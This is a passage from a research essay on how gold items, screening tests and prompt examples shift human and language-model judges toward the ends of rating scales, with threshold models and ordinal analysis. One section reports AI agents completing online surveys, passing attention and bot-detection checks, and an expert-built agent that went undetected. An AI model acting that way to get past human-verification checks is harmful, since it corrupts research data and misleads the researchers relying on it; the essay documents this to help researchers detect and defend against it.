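A test made of clear-cut examples can have this effect, depending on how the researcher scores it. Suppose 40% of applicants are cautious and put 20% of their ordinary ratings at the ends of a five-point scale, while the rest put 60% there. Across all applicants, 44% of ratings are at the ends. The applicants take a ten-item test comparing human text with random text, with a pass mark of 7. The cautious applicants answer "clearly" on 60% of the items and "somewhat" on the rest, while the others answer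 "clearly" on 95%.

| Scoring of the test | Cautious judges who pass | Others who pass | Endpoint share after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clearly" and "somewhat" both count as right | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Only "clearly" counts as right | 38% | 99.9% | 52% |

The stricter scoring raises the endpoint share by eight percentage points, although every applicant recognised the human text every time. That is more than half the 14-point rise in "definitely" answers that Clark and colleagues found after practice with feedback. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how selection could account for a substantial shift. Accepting "somewhat" on clear-cut items avoids this problem and still catches people who choose the random text.

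Agreement filters may instead shift ratings toward the middle of the scale. If most people answer near the middle, workers who use the ends disagree with the majority and are more likely to fail. This may have happened in the survey of Mechanical Turk workers, where answers clustered around the same common value and all three filters reduced the standard deviation.

Nobody seems to have measured how screening workers changes the share of ratings at the ends of the scale. *Balancing Quality and Variation* comes closest, but the spread and average error it reports don't determine that share, and its filters didn't use clear-cut test items. Zhang and colleagues report agreement, correlation and cost, but not how often workers who passed and workers who failed used the ends of a scale. Most published datasets can't be used to make this comparison, because researchers delete the answers of workers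 who fail.

An experiment could separate selection from a real change in how judges use the scale. Every applicant would rate one set of ordinary pairs before the test and a similar set afterwards, including those who failed. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the endpoint shares before and after the test, then

$$E_2^{\text{passed}} - E_1^{\text{all}} = \left(E_1^{\text{passed}} - E_1^{\text{all}}\right) + \left(E_2^{\text{passed}} - E_1^{\text{passed}}\right).$$

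The first bracket measures selection, and the second measures the change among the people who passed. Suppose all applicants start at 44%, while those who later pass start at 52% and rise to 58% after the test. Selection then accounts for eight of the 14 points, and changed habits account for six. A control group that rates both sets without taking a test would show how much of those six points comes from practice alone.

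## When the judge is a language model

Researchers designed most of the checks described so far to catch careless people. Since 2023, workers have been able to paste a task into a chatbot or have a program complete the whole job. Some researchers skip the crowd and use a language model as the judge, often with scored examples in its prompt (its input text). Those examples, too, may change the scores the model gives other items.

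### Crowd workers who use chatbots

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) gave an early estimate of how often crowd workers use language models. The researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to detect ChatGPT's writing, using 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT had produced from the same instructions. The classifier was 99% accurate on test data. It attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) to ChatGPT, or 15 (33%) when the researchers required 98% confidence. Keystroke logs were consistent with this result, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

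The sample was small, and the 95% intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%. The task was also unusually well suited to chatbots, because it was slow to do by hand and workers could paste in the full instructions. A chatbot saves less time for a worker who only has to click on a five-point scale.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, a follow-up from the same year, put the share at around 30% on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The summaries made with a model were good but resembled one another. This is a problem for filters that keep the workers who agree most with each other, because people using the same chatbot will tend to agree.

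Signs of copying are weaker evidence. According to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. In the 2023 study, however, workers pasted something into 41 of 46 summaries, often phrases from the abstract itself.

### Why obvious questions stopped working

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes a survey on its own. It passed attention checks, logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines 99.8% of the time.

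A question with an obvious answer catches people who haven't read it, but a program can process every item with almost no effort. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that language models also reliably follow complex instructions. Clear-cut examples don't screen them out either, because a language model can easily tell human text from random words.

Screening with obvious items can even raise the share of judges that are programs. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants are honest people who get 90% of the items right, 30 click at random, and 20 are programs that get 99.8% right. On a ten-item test with a pass mark of 7, about 49 honest people, one or two random clickers and all 20 programs would pass. Programs would then make up 28% of the judges, compared with 20% of the applicants.

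### Measurements on survey platforms in 2026

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many survey participants are really programs. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents (programs that can operate a website by themselves). Five tests rarely flagged the people but often caught the agents. The ordinary attention check was not among the five. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five tests.

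| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate among people tested in person. The percentages also include some real people, because a person at home may look up an answer or paste text, which nobody did while a research assistant watched. But the tests can miss a person who answers with a chatbot's help.

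Such answers can move an average rating. At the end of the survey, respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The Mechanical Turk group gave an average of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. The shift could be much smaller for ratings of text, because people who use AI to complete surveys may well approve of the practice, which would raise their ratings on this question in particular.

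Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports far lower rates from a study that Prolific funded. Prolific's detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The detector had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people, but that test included only five kinds of agent. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the detector. The study also recruited only participants with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the gap between 16% and 41%.

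Many of the bad answers may not come from language models. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author, thinks old-fashioned scripts produced the flagged responses, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots his team tested did better than people on nearly all measures. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes work by the researcher Litman, who found that apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and were filling in surveys for money. A question with an obvious answer still catches many of these respondents.

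### What platforms check instead

The platforms' main answer is to check the account as well as the survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that a program can complete one survey much more easily than it can stay on a panel. Prolific and CloudResearch keep a persistent identity, a history of behaviour across studies and device data for each respondent, and they look for unusual patterns across many respondents at once. One of the five authors was a Prolific employee and another had advised the company. Their distinction is still useful, because Westwood tested the program on a survey and not on a platform's admission procedures.

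In the 2026 measurements, the best single test within a survey used typing patterns. Most rating tasks involve little typing, so a team hiring judges would have to add a written question to use this test, much as Welleck and colleagues required reasons for choices in 2019.

These checks may not keep working. An expert who knew the whole set of tests and could practise on the survey built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never detected. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so using it would have lost money. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) consider this financial barrier weak because agents have quickly been getting cheaper to run. They expect a move toward cameras, eye tracking and biometric identification, and warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry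 would be the most likely to refuse. Screening judges this way would make it more certain that they were human, but would also make the panel less varied.

### How models use a scale without examples

A language model used as a judge doesn't need to be screened for spam, but models have tendencies in how they assign numbers, even when they are given no examples.

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models score political texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. The scores clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either 1 or 8. The share of scores at the endpoints would include the 1s but not the 8s, so for models it is safer to look at the whole distribution. The clusters also differed between models. When the models scored fear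 of immigration in survey answers, agreement between pairs of models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.08 to 0.78.

Part of the remedy is to use more than the model's top answer. A language model assigns a probability $p(k)$ to each possible score $k$, and researchers can take the weighted average

$$s = \frac{\sum_k k\,p(k)}{\sum_k p(k)}.$$

Suppose a model puts 60% on 8, 30% on 7 and 10% on 5 for one text, and 90% on 8 and 10% on 9 for another. Both texts get an 8 if only the top answer counts, but the averages weighted by probability are 7.4 and 8.1. In the tests by Licht and colleagues, averaging gave better measurements than direct scores or comparisons of two texts at a time. Averaging helps less when a model puts nearly all the probability on one number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that asking the model to reason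 step by step before it answers tends to concentrate the probability in this way, which can make the judgments worse.

The five models were small or dated by the standards of late 2026, but newer judges also differ in how they use the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models grade solutions to research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. The judges from OpenAI's gpt-oss family used most of the scale, while the Qwen judges' scores clustered near 10. For the gpt-oss judges, two other prompts with different scales hardly changed the ranking of the solutions, with correlations above 0.9. That is reassuring for rankings, though each score was an average of 64 judgments.

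Crowding at the top of the scale isn't always a fault. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) report in *Play Favorites* that the average scores nine models gave one another were mostly between 90% and 100% of the maximum. On a five-point scale, an average of 90% requires at least half of the scores to be 5s. But the texts were good, and the human ratings seem to have been lopsided too. All three annotators gave the same answer 81% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.28, which is typical when one answer dominates. So half of the scores can fall at an end of the scale even when the judge is shown no examples.

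### A scored answer in the prompt

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) wrote *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after coming across the problem by chance in their own work. They were using a model to grade a financial-advice assistant, and when they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers shifted. They don't report how large the shift was.

Their experiment used a related method, a reference answer to the same question with a score attached. Five models graded responses from 1 to 5, with and without a reference answer scored 5. For comparison, the researchers also reversed the order in which the prompt described the five scores, which should not affect the grades. The table covers 2,780 responses from one of their datasets.

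| Judge | Scores changed by reversing the descriptions | Scores changed by a reference marked 5 | Average change with the reference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 46% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 39% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 38% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 35% | 0.41 |

The reference changed more than a third of the scores, but a trivial reordering changed a quarter or more for most of the judges, so instability may account for much of the first figure. Not all of the change was harmful, since scores agreed best with human ratings when the reference was marked 5. This is presumably because a full-mark answer also shows the judge what a correct response contains.

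The reference's score strongly affected the judges' ratings. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write worse references to match the descriptions of scores 1 to 4. When the prompt included one of these, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the response a score similar to the reference's. A reference with a score of 5 did not distort the distribution in this way. DeepSeek-V3 already gave more than half of the responses a 5 without any reference, so its scores had less room to rise. A very good reference may also have raised the standard for the response.

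As in the experiment by Santhanam and colleagues, the text and its score changed together, so either could have shifted the ratings. Testing a worse reference with no score, or with the wrong score, would separate their effects.

### The number, order and mix of examples

There is less evidence about sets of examples. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret images, gives its judge several scored examples because, it reports, a single one led to repetitive scores. A judge that copies the score it has seen would produce this result, but the paper's description of its prompts includes no figures for the difference. In the tests on political texts, examples chosen to mark different points of the scale did not consistently produce more accurate scores than five examples drawn at random, though they may still have changed the distribution of scores.

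The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that order can matter, but it reversed descriptions of scores rather than examples. One precaution is to vary the examples. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) used examples from all four levels of a research-quality scale and drew a new set for each prompt, so an article scored five times was usually scored with five different combinations.

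*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) includes the closest thing to clear-cut examples. Ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, using three prompts and four numerical scales, for a total of 120 designs per quality. The short prompt with examples contained three, which in the printed toxicity version are sentences scored 1, 4 and 7. The researchers chose sentences on which human raters agreed and whose average rating was close to the intended score. A longer prompt had more examples, a description of every point on the scale and a procedure to follow.

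The table shows how far the judges' ratings were from the average human rating, in points on a seven-point scale. "Bias" is the absolute difference between the overall averages, and "error" is the typical difference on a single sentence.

| Prompt | Sentiment: bias | Sentiment: error | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Three examples | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
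| Longer prompt | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Changing the prompt typically moved a judge's bias by 0.05 points for sentiment and 0.15 for toxicity. Changing the scale moved it by up to 0.93 points. Most of that came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity too high. This was probably because 0 looks like the natural score for a harmless sentence, although the correct score is −3. Excluding that scale, the toxicity bias was 0.14 with no examples, 0.10 with three and 0.11 with the longer prompt, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by making a confusing scale clearer.

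### Extreme examples and endpoint share in models

None of these experiments measures whether judges use the ends of the scale more often when their examples come only from the ends than when they come from the whole scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff come closest, but their short prompt includes an example from the middle, and its instructions are more detailed than those in the prompt without examples. They report averages and errors, but not how often the judges used the ends. The errors fell slightly with three examples, so any shift toward the ends wasn't large enough to make the scores less accurate overall.

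The pull toward references marked 1 to 4 suggests that judges shown only 1s and 7s might give more of both. The reference marked 5 is a reason for doubt. My own guess would be worth little here, and the experiment is cheap, because the same model can score every text under each prompt with no memory of the others. Take 500 texts, and suppose that examples from the ends move 15% of the scores to the ends and 5% away from them. The endpoint share then rises by 10 points, with a standard error of

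$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 + 0.05 - 0.10^2}{500}} \approx 0.019,$$

so the rise would be about five standard errors. A team would need to repeat this with several models, since 500 texts make the result precise only for the model that scored them.

### From prompted models to people

Even a clear result of that kind would not show how clear-cut examples affect crowd workers. A model has the examples in its prompt every time it scores a text, which is closer to a listening test where the anchors are always available than to a quiz before the work. Crowd workers see the examples once or occasionally. They may carry a shifted threshold into later ratings, as Wolfe's participants did, but a model that gets a fresh prompt for each text keeps nothing from earlier ones.

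Language models and people can give similar scores for different reasons. Licht and colleagues suspect that models favour certain numbers because those numbers were common in the training text. In one large text collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". A person who avoids the middle of a scale may instead be trying to look decisive, or may have learned from feedback that "clearly" is usually right.

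Selection has no counterpart either, because a single model has no cautious members for a test to reject. Even if the model is asked 200 times, all the ratings come from the same rater.

The model judges in the October 2026 comparison were typically within 0.11 points of the human average, but this doesn't show whether people would have reacted to the examples in the same way, because the human raters had not been given the three prompts. Experiments on models can suggest which sets of examples are worth trying on people. They can also mislead about crowd data more directly if some participants in a trial have handed the examples and the ratings to a chatbot.

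## What a shift toward the extremes does to a comparison between models

When human or language model judges shift their ratings toward the ends of the scale, the shift matters most if it changes which system wins, how large its lead looks, or how many ratings it takes to detect the lead. We can calculate all three using a simple model of how judges choose a rating.

### From impressions to ratings

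In this model, a judge forms an impression of a text's quality and reports the scale point whose range contains that impression. The borders between the ranges are the judge's thresholds, and a five-point scale has four of them. If impressions of a system's texts follow a bell curve with average $q$ and standard deviation 1, the chance of rating $k$ is

$$P(k) = \Phi(\tau_k - q) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - q),$$

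where $\tau_k$ is the threshold between $k$ and $k+1$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The lowest range has no lower border and the highest has no upper one.

Researchers can't observe impressions, but they can use the ratings to estimate the thresholds between one rating and the next. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, give an example in which 10% of the ratings are 1s and 15% are 2s. On a standard bell curve, 10% of the area lies below −1.28 and 25% lies below −0.67, so those are the first two thresholds.

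Suppose ordinary judges have thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, and training on obvious examples moves these thresholds to ±0.4 and ±0.8. The trained judges then give a 1 or a 5 much more readily. The table shows the effect on two pairs of systems. The middling pair has qualities of 0 and 0.3, and the strong pair has qualities of 1.5 and 1.8, so the true difference is 0.3 in both pairs.

| | Middling pair, ordinary judges | Middling pair, trained judges | Strong pair, ordinary judges | Strong pair, trained judges |
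|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings | 3.00 and 3.29 | 3.00 and 3.39 | 4.32 and 4.51 | 4.58 and 4.74 |
| Gap | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gap divided by the weaker system's standard deviation | 0.285 | 0.279 | 0.242 | 0.191 |
| Endpoint share, weaker system | 13% | 42% | 50% | 77% |
| Chance that one rating of each system will tie | 27% | 22% | 42% | 65% |
| Ratings needed per system | 191 | 197 | 237 | 350 |

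The last row gives the number of independent ratings needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

For the middling pair, the raw gap grows by about a third, so the better system's lead looks more impressive. But the ratings also spread out, which nearly offsets the larger gap, so a significance test is about as likely to detect the difference as before.

The two strong systems become harder to tell apart, because most impressions of both now lie above the top threshold and judges give both a 5. Detecting the difference takes almost 50% more ratings. Standardising each judge's scores, as is done in machine translation, doesn't recover the lost distinctions.

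Many evaluations are too small to make up for that loss. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey that found that the median evaluation used 100 generated texts and only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis. With 100 texts per system and three independent ratings of each, a team would have enough data to distinguish the strong pair if it used ordinary judges, but not if it used trained ones.

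The same model works for side-by-side comparisons if a judge's impression is of the difference between two texts. Suppose judges find A better than B by 0.3 on average. Ordinary judges then choose A 42% of the time, "no difference" 37% and B 21%. Trained judges choose A 46% of the time, "no difference" 30% and B 24%. A's lead rises slightly, from 20.9 to 21.8 percentage points, but its share of the votes falls from 66.5% to 65.5% when "no difference" votes are excluded. The shift therefore seems to help A if researchers calculate the win rate as a lead, and to hurt it if they calculate it as a share of those votes. If only the outer thresholds move, neither figure changes, so the collapsed scale in Microsoft's comparisons can hide such a shift.

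### When the wrong system comes out ahead

Moving the thresholds inward doesn't reverse the order of either pair in the table, except by chance in a small sample, because at every point on the scale the better system has a smaller share of ratings at or below that point. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, explain that this condition, called stochastic dominance, guarantees that the averages stay in the same order. They recommend testing for it before comparing averages.

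The condition can fail when one system is less consistent than the other. Suppose a steady system has an average quality of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, while an erratic one has an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 2. Ordinary judges rate the erratic system higher, 3.60 to 3.57, but trained judges rate the steady one higher, 3.76 to 3.66. Many of the steady system's texts are good but not outstanding, and trained judges give these a 5. Its share of 5s therefore rises from 18% to 42%, while the erratic system's rises only from 38% to 52%.

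Comparing scores across papers is even riskier, because different judges rated the systems. In the table, trained judges give the system at 1.5 an average of 4.58, while ordinary judges give the system at 1.8 an average of 4.51. Someone who read the first score in one paper and the second in another would pick the worse system.

### The objection to averaging at all

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that averaging Likert ratings is unsound even when nothing has shifted the judges' thresholds. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and nobody can verify that judges see it that way. Even with equal steps, rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose a judge values texts from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. A system whose texts are all worth 2.9 gets an average rating of 3. Another system, whose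 texts are worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, gets 3.5, although its average value is 2.6.

Rounding distorts a comparison by at most one point, so it can reverse the order of two systems only when their scores are close. Scores are often close, because most new systems are small improvements on old ones.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's first remedy is a continuous scale. They also recommend showing judges the best and worst possible outputs, so that everyone's scale has the same two ends. This advice is probably the best argument for clear-cut examples, but they limit it to tasks such as machine translation, where the ideal outputs are few and well defined. Good stories differ too much for one of them to mark the top of the scale.

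For stories, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking judges about the systems directly. Ninety crowd workers each read five stories by humans and five by each of four sizes of GPT-3. They then estimated the chance that one writer, human or model, was better than another, and also rated the stories from 1 to 5. Earlier research led Ethayarajh and Jurafsky to expect five results, including a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. The workers' estimates produced all five results, while their ratings produced only two.

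That contrast depends on the significance level, which was 10%. At the more usual 5%, the new method gives four of the expected results instead of five, and the ratings give three instead of two. The ratings gain one because people were expected to have no preference between human stories and the largest model's, and a stricter test is less likely to find a preference. The ratings still missed two of the three expected differences between model sizes, while the new method found all three.

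*Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports average ratings and quotes a defender of the practice, who says that researchers can use standard tests on Likert data "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Many researchers evidently agree. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordered ratings assumed equal steps between points on the scale.

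Under the threshold model, average ratings put equally consistent systems in the right order if the same judges rate them all and there are enough ratings. The size of the gap between averages means little unless we also know the spread of the ratings. The order may be wrong if the systems differ in consistency or were rated by different judges.

### Four explanations for the same ratings

A high endpoint share can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different test.

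| Cause | How it produces extreme ratings | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned endpoints | Feedback teaches judges that the right answer is usually at an end of the scale | Show two groups the same examples, one with the answers and one without |
| Changed range | Judges stretch the scale to fit a narrow range of quality | Have judges rate the same texts among different neighbours |
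| Selection | People who avoid the middle are more likely to pass the test | Collect ratings before the test, and keep those of people who fail it |
| Extreme items | The texts really are very good or very bad | Have judges who saw no training examples rate the same texts |

Extreme ratings need no correction when the items themselves are extreme. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), most ratings for repetition were 7 out of 7 because most of the summaries repeated nothing. More extreme ratings can also accompany better agreement between raters. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) found that scores tended to move toward the extremes when they replaced a five-point scale with a ten-point one. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.04 to 0.13 on one set of news summaries and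 from 0.22 to 0.30 on another.

The causes of a shift toward the extremes are hard to tell apart, as a pilot study in *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) shows. The team wanted to train a model to ask good questions about research papers. Annotators rated questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding (whether the question engaged with the paper's content). A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, and the team then switched to scores of 0 and 1.

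The researchers did all the annotation themselves, so a qualification test for crowd workers can't explain the pattern. The other causes remain plausible. Many of the questions may have been very poor. In the main study, which used the new scores, questions from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, met each criterion only 1% or 2% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for questions by human reviewers. If the pilot included similar questions, the researchers could also have treated them as the bottom of the scale and rated ordinary questions closer to the top.

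The annotators may also have thought of the scale in terms of its two ends. The criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a question demands real thought, so it isn't clear what a 3 would mean. The paper illustrates each criterion with one high-quality and one low-quality question and nothing in between, although these examples may date from after the pilot.

The annotators' personal habits could also have contributed. Four people annotated the main study. If the same four split the pilot equally and two of them never used the middle of the scale, the other two must still have put more than 70% of their ratings at the ends. One or two unusual annotators therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

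The 85% figure alone can't show whether ratings fell at the ends of the scale because of the annotators' thresholds or the questions' quality, since either could produce it in the threshold model. If every question were of average quality, annotators with outer thresholds at ±0.19 would put 85% of their ratings at the ends. Annotators with ordinary outer thresholds of ±1.5 would do the same if half of the questions had a quality of 2.54 and the other half −2.54. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that a model with freely adjustable thresholds can reproduce any distribution of ratings.

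Several ratings of the same question would help distinguish average questions from extreme ones. Two annotators who both chose an end of the scale would choose opposite ends about half the time if the questions were average and the thresholds close together, but would almost always choose the same end if the questions were extreme. Sharma and colleagues report high agreement in the main study, which suggests that the questions differed in quality. But those annotators were using two scores instead of five, so their agreement is weak evidence of how far apart the questions were.

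### Choosing between texts

One way to avoid thresholds is to make judges pick the better of two texts, with no option for a tie. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, give the standard formula for the chance that text $i$ beats text $j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the impressions. With $\sigma = 1$ and a difference of 0.3, the better system wins 58.4% of the time. This is true for the middling pair and the strong pair, and for ordinary and trained judges. A "no difference" button brings thresholds back, because each judge must decide how small a difference counts as none.

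Forced choices do not always require less reading than ratings. Detecting a win rate of 58.4% takes about 276 comparisons, or 552 texts to read. Rating takes 382 texts for the middling pair with ordinary judges and 700 for the strong pair with trained judges. Forced choices therefore help most when the ratings of good systems cluster at the top of the scale.

The results from Tang and colleagues fit this. Workers either rated four summaries of an article on a five-point scale or picked the most and least accurate, a method called best-worst scaling. On one dataset, where many summaries earned a 4 or 5, the correlation between system scores from two halves of the data was 0.88 for best-worst scaling and 0.46 for ratings. On the other, where quality varied more, it was 0.90 for best-worst scaling and 0.93 for ratings. Each correlation is based on only four systems, so small differences mean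 little.

Ranking or choosing between outputs is not always more reliable than rating them. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* found ranking more reliable than Likert ratings for coherence but not for repetition. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) found that best-worst choices between chatbot replies were no more consistent than six-point ratings. Consistency on readability was 0.75 for both methods, and on coherence it was 0.80 for choices and 0.83 for ratings. Scoring replies against a human reply marked 100 gave the highest consistency, at 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence, though anchoring may have contributed.

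Direct comparisons also have no clear advantage when the judges are language models. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between direct comparisons and comparisons derived from single scores. Many models gave every reply the same score, so every pair derived from their scores was a tie. When scores did vary, they could work better than direct comparisons. For one model's judgments of coherence, agreement was 0.35 with single scores and 0.25 with direct comparisons.

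Sakaguchi and Van Durme used a hybrid method in which workers scored five items on one screen. The researchers chose items that had uncertain scores and were close in quality. On several tasks, two annotations per item produced ratings about as good as three did with existing methods.

Pairwise choices also resist careless judges fairly well. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023), Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues found in simulations that pairwise choices withstood spam better than majority votes on yes-or-no labels. They did not compare pairwise choices with averages on a five-point scale. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also estimates each rater's reliability along with the quality of the items, and reports more consistent rankings. Two of its authors worked for a company that sells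 this kind of ranking.

Ranking models by people's choices also involves assumptions. Narimanzadeh and colleagues combined the choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that Elo rankings depend on the order of the comparisons, and that people's choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Simple win rates avoid both problems, but they count a narrow win the same as a large one. The erratic system described earlier would win 55% of forced choices against the steady one, but it could still be a poor choice for a user who can't tolerate its worst texts.

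Removing the thresholds also doesn't correct preferences that judges picked up from the training examples, such as favoring fluent text over odd but human replies.

### Estimating the thresholds

Researchers who have already collected ratings can fit an ordinal model, which estimates the thresholds along with the difference between the systems. With enough data, the model would recover the true difference of 0.3 in every column of the table. It can also make better use of small samples because it treats a 5 as evidence that a 4 is likely too, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out.

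In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) found in simulated evaluations that an ordinal model with 50 texts detected differences about as often as a standard model with 100. They generated the data from an ordinal model, which favours that type of analysis. The reduction in sample size must also depend on how judges and texts vary, because it is much smaller in the simple example here. For the middling pair with ordinary judges, even a researcher who could observe every impression directly would need 174 ratings per system instead of 191.

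Most of the precision lost for the strong pair can't be recovered through analysis, because a judge who gives two texts a 5 leaves no record of which one they preferred. With trained judges, even the best possible ordinal analysis needs about 330 ratings per system, compared with 350 for plain averages.

Ordinal models can also reveal that a scale isn't working, as Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, showed with nine language models. The models answered ten questions about each of nearly 6,000 social media comments, such as whether a comment called for violence. The analysis used

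$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question, $\alpha$ is how high a bar the rater sets, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for answer $k$.

For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were in the wrong order, which happens when a middle answer is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. The models still agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on violence, so judges can agree closely while barely using part of the scale. The questions themselves may be partly the cause, since the genocide question had already been reduced to two answers in the original work on the dataset because of how people used it.

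In this model, $\alpha$ measures how harsh or lenient a rater is overall, but not whether the rater avoids the middle of the scale. To measure the effect of clear-cut examples, researchers would have to estimate separate thresholds for trained and untrained raters, and both groups would have to rate the same texts. Otherwise, a difference in the quality of the texts could appear as a difference in thresholds.

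### Changing the gold items

Better analysis doesn't stop the examples from shifting the judges' ratings. Dropping training would be a poor solution, because judges need to know what the question means. Howcroft and Rieser credit clear definitions, guidance and training with reducing the noise in one of their datasets.

Showing examples from the whole scale, as in the Goldilocks experiments, is more promising, though nobody has tested it on comparisons of two long texts.

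Using different items for teaching and for catching spam looks like a sound precaution. The teaching items can be realistic pairs with explanations, including some for which the right answer is "somewhat better". The obvious items can be hidden in the work and given no feedback, with "somewhat better" also accepted as correct. Wolfe's results on feedback support this only indirectly, since the skin lesions were not obvious test cases. The hidden items may still change the range of quality that judges have in mind.

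With little extra work, researchers could publish the gold items, the answers they accepted, whether judges saw those answers, and how many people failed. They could also publish how often each system received each point on the scale. With five counts per system instead of one average, readers can calculate the share of ratings at the endpoints, check for stochastic dominance and fit an ordinal model. If researchers also release the ratings of people who failed a check during the work, others can test whether excluding those ratings changed which system won.
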